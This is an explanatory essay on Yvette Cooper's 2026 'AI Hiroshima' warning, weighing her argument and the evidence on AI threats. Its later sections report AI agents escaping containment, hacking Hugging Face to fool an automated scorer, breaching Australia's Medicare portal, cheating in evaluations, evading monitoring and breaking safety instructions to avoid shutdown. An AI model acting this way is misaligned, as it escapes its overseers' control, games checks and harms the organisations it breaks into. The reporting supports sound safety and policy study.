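# Yvette Cooper's July 2026 warning of an "AI Hiroshima" and her call for international rules

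## What Yvette Cooper said, and her argument step by step

On 6 July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then the United Kingdom's Foreign Secretary, published an essay urging governments to agree international rules for artificial intelligence before a disaster forces them to. She wrote that governments reached agreement on nuclear technology only after the world had seen its power at Hiroshima, the Japanese city on which the United States dropped an atomic bomb in August 1945. "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act," she added. Headline writers shortened this to "AI Hiroshima", meaning a catastrophe caused by AI that would shock governments into agreeing rules.

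Cooper's essay, *Britain's place in the new world order* (2026), came out in The World Today, the magazine of Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs. She opened with war in Europe, a closed strait that had pushed up petrol prices, cyberattacks on British firms and smuggling gangs, and she described a "perfect storm" of geopolitical instability, economic coercion, technological change and climate damage. She also argued for closer ties with Europe and less dependence on the United States. The warning about AI is one passage in a nine-minute essay on foreign policy in general, so it can't be expected to have the detail of a policy paper.

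Most people have seen only parts of that passage. Chatham House lets anyone read the current issue of its quarterly but restricts earlier issues to members and subscribers, according to the page for *The World Today* (2026). The magazine has since published an autumn issue on AI, so readers without access can see only the first few paragraphs of Cooper's essay and whatever journalists quoted. Some of those journalists were quoting a statement released before the essay appeared.

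The other source for her views is an interview with the Guardian. *Загроза десятиліття* (2026), a Ukrainian report from InternetUA, links to the interview, and the link gives the date as 5 July. Many outlets combined the essay and the interview in their coverage, but some well-known lines appear only in the interview.

### Two weeks before a change of government

Cooper published the essay as Foreign Secretary, exactly two weeks before Keir Starmer's government ended. Starmer had announced on 22 June that he would resign as prime minister, and Andy Burnham confirmed that he would try to succeed him, according to the Associated Press' *Starmer announces he'll resign as UK prime minister* (2026). CBS News' *British Prime Minister Keir Starmer announces resignation* reports that the announcement came weeks after heavy losses in local elections and during a challenge from inside the Labour Party.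 Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July, according to Xinhua's *British new PM Burnham forms new cabinet* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), the official list of that day's posts, names Ed Miliband as Foreign Secretary and Cooper as Health Secretary.

Some of the press saw the essay as, in part, Cooper's bid to keep her job. The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules* offered a "domestic reading" in which a sweeping statement on foreign policy was also "a marker of ambition", made while Labour figures were positioning themselves for a Burnham government. The circumstances fit that reading. Cooper had endorsed Burnham in a television interview within days of Starmer's announcement, as Civil Service World's *Sacked FCDO perm sec 'could return to government'* notes. On 23 June The National (2026) was already discussing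 who might replace her if Burnham moved her, and it named David Miliband, Ed's brother and a former Foreign Secretary. By 12 July there had been days of "intense speculation" about his return, according to The Spectator Australia's *David Miliband would be a disastrous foreign secretary* (2026). However, The Next Web cited nobody who knew Cooper's motives, and she could have wanted to keep her job and also believed what she wrote.

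The timing matters mainly because it left other people to act on Cooper's call for Britain to lead a long international negotiation. Chatham House introduced Burnham's foreign policy in an August podcast, *The foreign policy challenges Labour can't ignore* (2026), by describing him as "not known for his interest in foreign affairs".

### Her statements on AI

Cooper used the nuclear comparison in two ways, one of which was as a model. She saw "clear parallels" between what AI needs and the consensus on nuclear safety that Britain helped to build after the Second World War, which led to accords that let states develop nuclear power while containing nuclear weapons. Bernama's *UK's Cooper*, which carries a PA Media and dpa report, preserves this part of the essay most fully. Cooper said there are "no such agreements between global powers on AI", a gap she wanted to fill.

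Cooper also used the nuclear comparison to warn about timing. In her account, "international agreement came only after the world saw the terrifying power" of the bomb and asked what would happen if it "fell into the wrong hands". Her next sentence is the one about an AI equivalent of Hiroshima.

Cooper was vaguer about what she wanted instead of waiting. Bloomberg's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026) quotes her as saying that people can enjoy the "amazing opportunities" of "frontier technologies" only with "sufficient international consensus on how to approach safety and guardrails". The usual policy term is "frontier AI", which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "Frontier technologies" is looser and could include more than AI. "Guardrails" covers limits and safety requirements on how companies and states build and use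 AI, but leaves open whether the law would enforce them.

Cooper argued that Britain should get the talks started. "I believe we have to put our convening power to work," she wrote, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'*. Convening power is a state's ability to get others to meet and negotiate, but not to make them agree. As evidence that Britain has this power, she cited the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the first of its kind, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park.

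Several outlets add that she called on the United States and China to agree on safety principles. She very likely did, since accounts of the interview agree on it, but it is the reporters' paraphrases that name the two countries, while her quoted words refer to "global powers" and "pulling countries together". She was also talking to Chinese specialists. Shaoshan Liu, who directs research on robotics and AI at an institute in Shenzhen, mentions a recent discussion of AI with her there in *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first*.

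Two forecasts drew much of the attention, and they are easy to confuse. In the interview she said she thought AI would become "the dominant foreign policy issue that we deal with over the next two years". This forecast is about what will occupy diplomats, and it could come true without any catastrophe, for instance through disputes over chips and access to models. GMX's *Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper warns AI poses 'Hiroshima' threat without global rules* attributes the quote to the interview, though it also credits the idea to the essay.

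Cooper's other forecast is about danger, and she hedged it. Bloomberg reported that AI "may become" the "greatest security challenge of the next decade"; The Next Web, relying on Bloomberg, wrote "could become". Both outlets left the verb outside the quotation marks, so her exact word is uncertain, but InternetUA's Ukrainian version also has "may". Headline writers dropped the hedge. Bloomberg's headline states outright that AI poses the challenge, as does The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026). Cooper made AI a candidate for the decade's greatest challenge, alongside war in Europe and the other dangers in her opening paragraphs, but she didn't rank it first.

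### What others had her say

The coverage dropped her hedge, but it changed her reference to Hiroshima more. GMX reported that Cooper had warned of a "Hiroshima"-style threat to humanity, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East called it a "Hiroshima-level threat to humanity". The wording probably started with the Guardian, because the URL of its interview contains nearly the same phrase. Other outlets made the comparison stronger. CNN Indonesia's headline, *Ancaman AI Tanpa Regulasi Disebut Setara Tragedi Bom Hiroshima* (2026), equates the threat of unregulated AI with the tragedy of the bomb. In China, TechWeb's *英外交大臣发严厉警告* (2026) described her as comparing the harm from out-of-control AI to the nuclear blast and calling on China and the United States to take the lead in regulating it.

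These headlines all go back to one sentence, which is about when governments make rules. Cooper did not write in it that AI is as dangerous as an atomic bomb, or that a disaster is likely. The headlines do have some basis, because warning against waiting for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima implies that one could happen, and the comparison suggests a disaster on a large scale. The headline writers turned that implied scale into her main claim.

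TechWeb's "out-of-control" suggests a danger that Cooper did not name in the interview. People who work on AI risk distinguish misuse, in which people use AI for hostile or criminal ends, from loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them. Cooper named hostile states, state-backed criminals, extremists and terrorists, which are all cases of misuse. *UK Foreign Secretary Warns of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), a summary in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, goes further. It says she highlights "existential threats", a phrase that normally means threats to humanity's survival. The entry is labelled as AI-generated, and no published quotation from Cooper supports that wording.

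Cooper is also not quoted as supporting a moratorium on AI development. That idea comes from Statement's *British Foreign Secretary Warns of Hiroshima Moment for AI*, where a passage headed "A Moratorium" begins by describing her as "not alone in calling for an AI moratorium or tighter rules". The "or" could mean that she wants only tighter rules, but the passage goes on to people who did ask for a pause, such as the signatories of a 2023 open letter. In her quoted remarks, Cooper argues for guardrails because they let people benefit from the technology, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to stop it.

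Graham Turner's *UK Gov Steps Up Action on AI Security Risks*, for the trade site Digit, is the hardest report to place. Turner described a forthcoming speech in which Cooper would call technology companies' voluntary commitments insufficient and demand binding international guardrails. She would also propose "dynamic regulation" that adapts as AI improves and could include stricter testing of language models before release. Turner also quoted a line from a draft, that the coming decade's security "is being written today in the code of AI laboratories".

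If Turner's account is accurate, Cooper's position was much firmer than the essay suggests. Parts of the account match the other coverage, including the ranking of AI as a security challenge and the reference to Bletchley Park. But Bloomberg, PA Media and The Next Web all describe an essay, and none of them mentions a speech, carries the quotation from the draft or reports that she asked for binding rules. Turner may have seen an early version that officials later softened, or material from another source. The demand for binding rules is unconfirmed until a second source reports it, so it would be a mistake to hold Cooper to it or credit her with it.

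### The argument in five premises

With the misreportings set aside, the quoted passages contain an argument. Cooper didn't number her steps, and two of them she left unsaid. Written out, it runs like this:

1. Governments reached agreement on nuclear technology only after Hiroshima.
2. AI could do harm on a scale that calls for comparable rules.
3. No comparable agreements on AI exist between the major powers.
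4. Governments can agree rules before a disaster happens.
5. Britain can bring the powers together.

Conclusion: Britain should act now to get international rules on AI agreed.

The claims about nuclear history (1) and the missing agreements (3) are close to her own words, and anyone can check them against the record. The claim that Britain can bring the powers together (5) is also nearly explicit, but she wrote of convening governments, and her conclusion also requires those governments to agree on something.

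The claim about scale (2) is one of the two she did not state. In the quoted sentences, she doesn't say how large a harm she had in mind or how it would happen. The reader has to infer the claim from the Hiroshima image, the hedged forecast about the next decade and a reference to "profound new global risks". It also combines two claims: that AI might do enormous harm, and that international rules are the right remedy. The first could be true without the second if, for example, the harm came mostly from people whom no agreement between governments would restrain.

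The other unstated step is that governments can agree before a disaster (4). She offered no argument for it in any published quotation, but her argument needs it, because urging governments to act before a catastrophe makes little sense if they only ever act afterwards.

This is the weakest step in the argument. If agreement on nuclear technology came only after Hiroshima, then the one precedent Cooper relied on is a case of governments failing to do what she now asked of them. A sceptic could accept her whole account of nuclear history and conclude that AI rules will have to wait for a disaster too. Cooper evidently drew the opposite lesson, that people who know what happened last time can do better. That may be right, but the nuclear case isn't evidence for it. Better evidence would be dangers that governments regulated before the worst happened, or features of AI that make early agreement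 easier than it was in 1945.

Her argument also depends on what she means by "only". She may mean just that the agreements came after Hiroshima, or she may mean that there would have been no agreements without the shock. The second claim makes waiting look so dangerous, but it is far harder to establish because it requires knowing what governments would have done if nobody had used the bomb.

Cooper could most easily do without the premise that made the headlines. If historians showed that nuclear agreement owed little to Hiroshima, she would lose her best line, but the case for early rules on AI would stand. It might even be stronger, since there would be less reason to think that governments need a catastrophe to move them. Without the claim about scale, however, the case would lose its urgency. If governments cannot agree in advance, the most Britain could usefully do is draft rules and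 keep them ready for use after a disaster. And if Britain cannot bring the powers together, perhaps somebody should still act now, but it isn't clear that Britain should.

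## The threats she named and the evidence for them

Cooper's case for early rules is urgent only if AI could do enormous harm, and she supported that idea mostly by listing people who might do it. In the Guardian interview, which GMX quotes at length, she called them "malign actors who will use technology against us". She meant criminals, extremists, terrorists and those behind hybrid threats, which are hostile acts by states short of open war, such as cyberattacks, sabotage and disinformation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East paraphrases her as saying that she had seen AI and robotics do remarkable things in healthcare, but that people were also using them in ways that affect warfare, crime and social cohesion.

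Most of the threats Cooper named involve people misusing AI. An army may use AI lawfully, so "misuse" does not always describe its use in war, but the danger there still comes from what people choose to do with the technology. Her line about nuclear technology falling "into the wrong hands" is also about misuse. None of the passages that journalists quoted from the essay or the interview mention people losing control of AI.

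The omission affects what the rules would have to do. Rules against misuse mostly determine who may use a powerful model, which requests its developer must block and whom the police can prosecute. Rules against loss of control have to bind developers even when every user is honest, because a model can go wrong without being misused. They might require a company to test a model before anyone relies on it, keep its actions visible to human overseers and be able to stop it.

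The two dangers also give governments different incentives to sign a treaty. Some of the states whose agreement Cooper wanted may carry out hybrid attacks, so a treaty against misuse would require them to give up something they find useful. Presumably no government wants an AI system that its own officials can't control.

Five days before Cooper's essay, a panel of 40 scientists and experts set up by the UN General Assembly warned of both dangers. The panel wrote in its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its examples include novices using AI for fraud, hacking or biotechnology, and the lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in the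 press release (United Nations, 2026) that science cannot guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users".

The panel's concerns overlap with Cooper's on misuse but are not the same, although Bernama's wire report implied they were by placing the panel's "catastrophic outcomes" line next to her remarks. The panel's finding is a broad consensus about what may happen, and no member had to endorse every point, so it is better read as a sign that serious people share the worry than as a measurement of the danger.

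### Cyberattacks

Of the threats she named, cyberattacks have the best evidence, and much of it comes from her own government. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities. In spring 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic had announced on 7 April and offered only to selected organisations.

The main test in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's computer network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack unaided in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before. The next best, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6,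 averaged 16 steps.

Results improved within weeks. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved "Cooling Tower", a second simulation focused on the technology that runs physical equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in that simulation. GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so more than one company's model had the ability.

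These were easy targets, though. AISI told the models to attack and started them inside the network, when getting inside is a large part of a real intruder's job. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked the usual defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", but could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. The finding is still serious because many real organisations are small and weakly defended, but it is far from showing that a model could shut down a power grid.

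The tests probably understate the danger in one respect. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, but performance was still rising at that limit, and an attacker with more money could use more.

AISI also tracks the pace of change with a set of narrower hacking tasks. It measures each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it, then estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI does not know whether they belong to a new, faster trend, partly because the test had become nearly too easy for them. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more. The exact doubling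 time is uncertain because there were so few of these long tasks and AISI had timed few humans on them, but AISI found the same rapid growth under different methods and in outside data on software tasks.

The most important factor in whether such abilities reach Cooper's "wrong hands" may be how long a company can keep them to itself. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in a blog summary that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, open-weight models that anyone can download and run, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the gap has not widened since, anyone can now download a model roughly as capable as those AISI tested in the spring. Restricting access to a new model therefore gives defenders only months to repair their systems.

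Intelligence agencies were using similar timescales. On 22 June the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action, which the US National Security Agency published as the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They wrote that adversaries were already using AI, and that they expected frontier models soon to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. Bernama misread this as meaning that AI-powered cyberattacks could be months away.

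The Five Eyes statement gives no data. It recommends installing security updates faster, replacing unsupported systems, limiting who can log in and rehearsing for a breach. The agencies conceded that "these actions are not new", and none of the measures needs a treaty. The statement therefore supports Cooper on the danger, but it gives little support to her claim that international rules are the remedy.

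In *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), the International Monetary Fund came closer to describing a disaster. It argued that because banks share much of their software, cloud services and payment networks, an AI model that finds a flaw in one widely used system has found it in many institutions at once. If attackers hit several of them together, payments could fail, depositors and lenders could lose confidence, and banks might have to sell assets at fire-sale prices. The IMF called this a potential "macro-financial shock".

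This chain of steps is plausible, but it is not a forecast. The IMF itself listed reasons why it had not happened: few people had access to the most capable models, and specialised financial software is harder to attack than open-source code. It expected both protections to erode quickly. Unlike the Five Eyes agencies, it asked for more international coordination, arguing that attackers will look for countries with weak defences. By this it meant financial supervision, information sharing and help for poorer countries, which is quite different from the agreement on AI safety that Cooper wanted.

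The same skill serves attackers and defenders, so the danger depends largely on which side gains more. The UN panel collected examples from the weeks after Mythos Preview appeared. Advanced models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in widely used video software, in code that automated tools had run 5 million times without detecting it. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, against 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers can no longer use those flaws against people who install the update. The IMF nonetheless thought attackers had the advantage, since exploiting a flaw can take less time than repairing it everywhere. That seems right for hospitals and small firms running old software, but less obviously so for a browser that updates itself.

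In her opening lines, Cooper mentioned hackers in distant countries whose attacks shut down British companies overnight. She did not attribute those attacks to AI, and criminals were shutting down firms long before AI could help them, so her example does not show how much of the problem is due to AI.

### Disinformation and social cohesion

Laboratory studies suggest that AI can be very persuasive. The UN panel cites research in which further training made a language model up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions added another 27%. In one experiment, a model optimised for persuasion shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. Other researchers judged between 15% and 40% of optimised models' claims to be probable misinformation, and the false claims were as persuasive as the true ones. Small open models can be just as persuasive, so this ability is already hard to restrict.

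However, people in an experiment have agreed to talk to a chatbot, while a foreign propagandist first has to get people's attention. The evidence that AI helps with this is much more mixed. Since 2024, OpenAI has repeatedly reported banning accounts behind covert influence campaigns, including Russian and Iranian ones. In May 2024 it reported that the campaigns it had found did not seem to have meaningfully increased their reach by using its services.

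The finding may not hold for campaigns that went undetected, and OpenAI can only see what people do with its own products. Models have also become much more capable since 2024. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat the laboratory figures as a measure of what propagandists achieve.

The threat to elections is harder to assess. According to the UN panel, researchers identified 82 deepfakes (realistic fake audio, images or video) of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. That is a modest number for a period with so many elections, but one well-timed fake can matter. Someone used a cloned voice of a sitting head of state in automated calls telling people not to vote in a primary. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election over digital interference. The dispute there is partly about how a platform's algorithm promoted one candidate, which is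 a different problem from AI-written propaganda, and the platform contests the findings.

The panel worries more about slow damage, in which people gradually lose the ability to tell true from false and liars can dismiss real evidence as fake. This may be the most accurate description of what AI does to social cohesion, but such damage is very unlike Hiroshima because no single day of it would shock governments into acting.

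### Crime, terrorism and war

Child abuse images are the clearest case of AI-enabled crime because the harm is already happening. The UN panel found that AI-generated sexual abuse material is circulating more often online and described the increase as exponential. People also use deepfake tools to make sexualised images of real children. Britain responded with criminal law, in 2025 becoming the first country to introduce laws against AI tools for generating sexualised images of children, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

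Those laws cover the tools as well as the images, so they are a small working example of a guardrail. But national laws have limited reach. A British court can punish someone in Britain who has such a tool, but the person who built it may live anywhere. That is a fair argument for cooperation between police forces and for similar laws in other countries, though neither obviously requires the United States and China to agree on how to develop frontier AI.

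The possible harm from terrorism is far larger, but the evidence is thinner. Officials worry mainly that AI could help extremists with biological or chemical weapons. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems over two years. The models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The institute could also get past the safeguards of every model it tested.

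These findings concern the knowledge models can provide and how well developers' safeguards work. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and the luck not to get caught, and a lack of knowledge may not be what has held most terrorists back. But knowledge is the part that AI changes, and a society that has relied on expertise being rare should worry when it stops being rare. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open biological models worked as a safeguard, but that the protection might not last if someone trained the model further.

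Cooper said little about warfare that anyone could test. Armed forces are adopting AI, and governments discuss autonomous weapons in separate talks at the UN. But to show that AI's effect on war is a threat, one would need evidence that it makes wars more likely, deadlier or harder to end. Metreweli (2026), the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, made part of this argument in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*. She said that states can easily misread one another because hostile acts short of war have no established norms, and that "increasingly available and autonomous tools" add to that danger. This is a reasonable concern from someone who sees secret intelligence, but she gave no example of AI having caused an escalation.

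### Is AI the decade's greatest security challenge?

Cooper's forecast that AI may become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade" is harder to assess than any single threat, because it requires comparing AI with other dangers on a common scale. GMX reports that she put AI alongside climate change, irregular migration and foreign interference, and her essay opens with the war in Europe. A proper comparison would consider how likely each danger is, how much harm it would do, how fast it is growing and how much worse it makes the others.

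Judged by harm done so far, AI is far from the greatest threat. Metreweli put Russia's casualties in Ukraine at over 1.6 million, including more than 600,000 dead, and that counts only one side of one war. Nothing people have done with AI in the categories Cooper named has caused comparable harm. Her forecast was about the coming decade, so the past can't refute it. But ranking AI above war relies on harms that have not happened yet, and the UN panel's "may" and the IMF's "could" are not estimates of how likely they are.

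The case for her warning is much stronger on speed. Few other dangers have an official measure that doubles within months, and governments that plan defence over decades and pass laws over years are badly placed to deal with that. The UN panel calls this an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Cooper makes the same point with her Hiroshima comparison, and it is the best reason to take her forecast seriously before the harm shows up in the statistics.

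The last criterion, how far AI worsens other threats, makes it hard to rank threats at all. Metreweli said that technological change is "accelerating the pace and scale of every threat". If so, AI is already part of the other threats on the list. An AI-written Russian forgery counts as both foreign interference and an AI threat, and counting it twice makes AI look larger. One could argue that AI is the greatest challenge because it worsens every other threat, or equally that Russia is the threat and AI is one of its tools. The evidence doesn't decide between these views because they differ only in how they classify the same threats.

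Metreweli, speaking five months after Cooper, named three connected forces (conflict, technology and the erosion of trust) and began with conflict rather than AI. Campaigners wanted the government to go further. In late July, an article in Fortune (2026) about the campaign group ControlAI quoted an interviewee who hoped to see "superintelligent AI" formally recognised as a national and global security threat. The term usually means AI far more capable than any human. The interviewee's hope suggests that Britain had not given it that status when Cooper wrote.

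Sceptics can also point out that much of the official advice is to do familiar things faster. If installing updates promptly, using better passwords and rehearsing emergency plans would stop most AI-assisted attacks, then AI has made neglecting these precautions riskier but hasn't created a new kind of danger. This argument is strong for ordinary cybercrime but less convincing for biological weapons, which have no equivalent of a software update. It also fails if attackers start finding flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

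Cooper's claim that AI "may" become the greatest challenge is defensible, mostly because of the speed of AI's development. The evidence on the threats she named does not support the headline claim that it already is.

### The danger she left out

Her forecast might have been easier to defend if she had included loss of control, and her own government had material on it. In May 2026, some weeks before her essay, AISI published a study of how AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. It followed up with results in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties of frontier models that let an overseer catch them doing something undesirable. It found that many of those properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

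Developers rely on such monitoring because they cannot guarantee that a model will behave as intended. Taylor and colleagues note that recent incidents, including one during AISI's own testing, show that models sometimes don't. Weaker monitoring would make people less likely to notice in time if a model acted against its developer's wishes, though it does not mean that models are trying to escape control. The UN panel adds that in laboratory settings AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them.

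Models' ability to recognise tests also weakens the evidence on misuse. Governments learn what a hostile user could do with a model largely by testing it, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. In July 2026, AISI reported that it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

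## What would count as an "AI Hiroshima"

Cooper warns of a disaster that would make governments negotiate, but her quoted remarks don't describe it. Each of the threats she lists could do serious harm without leading any government to negotiate. The obvious way to define an "AI Hiroshima" is by what made Hiroshima so hard for governments to ignore.

The bombing of Hiroshima was a single event that caused mass deaths. On 6 August 1945, one aircraft dropped one bomb that devastated the city in seconds. Early American surveys estimated about 70,000 deaths, while later Japanese estimates put the toll at about 140,000 by the end of that year. Open Magazine's *81 Years After Hiroshima, Japan Warns the World Against Forgetting the Cost* (2026) gives the higher figure. Historians often give the two numbers as a range because nobody knows exactly how many people were in the city or how many later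 died of burns and radiation.

The world learned of Hiroshima's destruction almost at once, and nobody disputed the cause, because the American president announced the bombing within a day. The bomb also showed what the new technology could do, which probably mattered more than the number of dead. Five months earlier, American bombers had killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night. But that raid took almost 300 aircraft carrying familiar incendiaries, and people don't remember it as the start of a new age.

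An AI Hiroshima would be a single event in which AI kills a great many people, the world sees it at once, nobody seriously disputes the cause, and everyone learns what AI can do. A disaster without one of these features might still prompt governments to act, but the more of them it lacks, the less useful the comparison with 1945 is for predicting what would follow.

"At once" describes the destruction of the city better than the harm to its people. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2026), in *The political implications of Hiroshima's scarred "maidens"*, writes about 25 young survivors who flew to the United States in May 1955, almost ten years after the bombing, so that surgeons could treat their scars. Everyone involved understood that the wounds were political as well as physical.

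Hiroshima was also a deliberate act of war by a state. The definition doesn't need to require this, because an AI catastrophe could also come from a crime, an accident or a system acting on nobody's orders. But the cause of Hiroshima was never in doubt partly because the country responsible wanted everyone to know. Whoever causes an AI disaster will probably want to hide it, or may not realise that they caused it.

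### Ideas that are easy to confuse with it

A "warning shot" is a smaller event that reveals a danger before the worst harm occurs. Cooper can't have meant this by "AI Hiroshima", because she wanted governments to act before one happened, and they could still act after a warning shot.

An accident like Chernobyl would be closer, but still different. Nobody intended the 1986 explosion of the Soviet nuclear reactor there, and the Soviet government kept quiet until monitors in Sweden detected the radiation two days later. About 30 people died in the first few months, and estimates of later cancer deaths still range from thousands to tens of thousands. An AI accident could easily follow this pattern, with an operator who conceals it and a death toll that experts dispute for decades.

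Slow, cumulative harm, such as a gradual loss of trust, is different again because it has no date.

The other extreme is a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to respond. *The Perfect Apocalypse* (Bryant, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. That is one researcher's judgement, and others put the chance near zero. But for anyone who takes the possibility seriously, Hiroshima is too mild a comparison, because it left governments in place that could negotiate afterwards. Cooper's advice not to wait would be even sounder if the risk were extinction, although the nuclear precedent would lend it little support.

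### The Hugging Face incident

Two days after Cooper's essay appeared, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, began an attack that the company now calls a warning shot "for us and for the world". OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. They had fewer safeguards than its public products, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, without any human telling them to, they got out, broke into parts of the company's own research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

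Chris Painter, who runs METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. He said roughly 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to share what they had found, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The journalist Yuqing Liu (2026) reports his testimony in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

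METR and another research group, Redwood Research, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents were working on 898 hacking problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and had already found a way to produce the answers by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

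Nobody died, and the damage was small relative to the skill involved. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI also took surprisingly long to discover that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the intruders had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly a day later. By the time it noticed, the threat to Hugging Face was over and the FBI already knew, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

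Governments reacted quickly, but mostly with statements, questions and proposals. By 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported the same day on a bill in the House of Representatives to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. A day later, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published a notice about the "significant opportunities and emerging risks" of such agents. In September, senators from both American parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*), and on 30 September the Senate subcommittee held its hearing, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,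 declined to attend. Earlier that month, Donald Trump had said that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction but was worried about losing the AI race.

The incident shared two of Hiroshima's features. Nobody seriously disputed its cause after 21 July, and it showed that hundreds of AI agents could cooperate to break into a real company. But it killed no one and gave the public nothing to see. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety company Apollo Research, told the senators that such incidents "are our warning shots" and that "next time, we may not be so lucky". The incident was also a clear case of loss of control, a danger Cooper did not mention in her quoted remarks.

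### The Medicare breach

When Cooper's essay came out, an AI agent had already broken into an allied government's computer system, and that government did not know. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament.

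OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after going back through what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told the Australians on 10 September, in an email to an address where the public reports security flaws. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare found the message the following afternoon. The warning reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email arrived, and about three months after the breach.

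The known damage is slight. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said much the same when he revealed the breach. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected and that Albanese described the hack in a speech at the United Nations.

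Albanese called the direct effects "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable". His government responded much more firmly than the damage alone would suggest. On 10 November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator, mandatory security rules, and penalties for companies that refuse independent checks or are slow to report cyber incidents. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. One suggests making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

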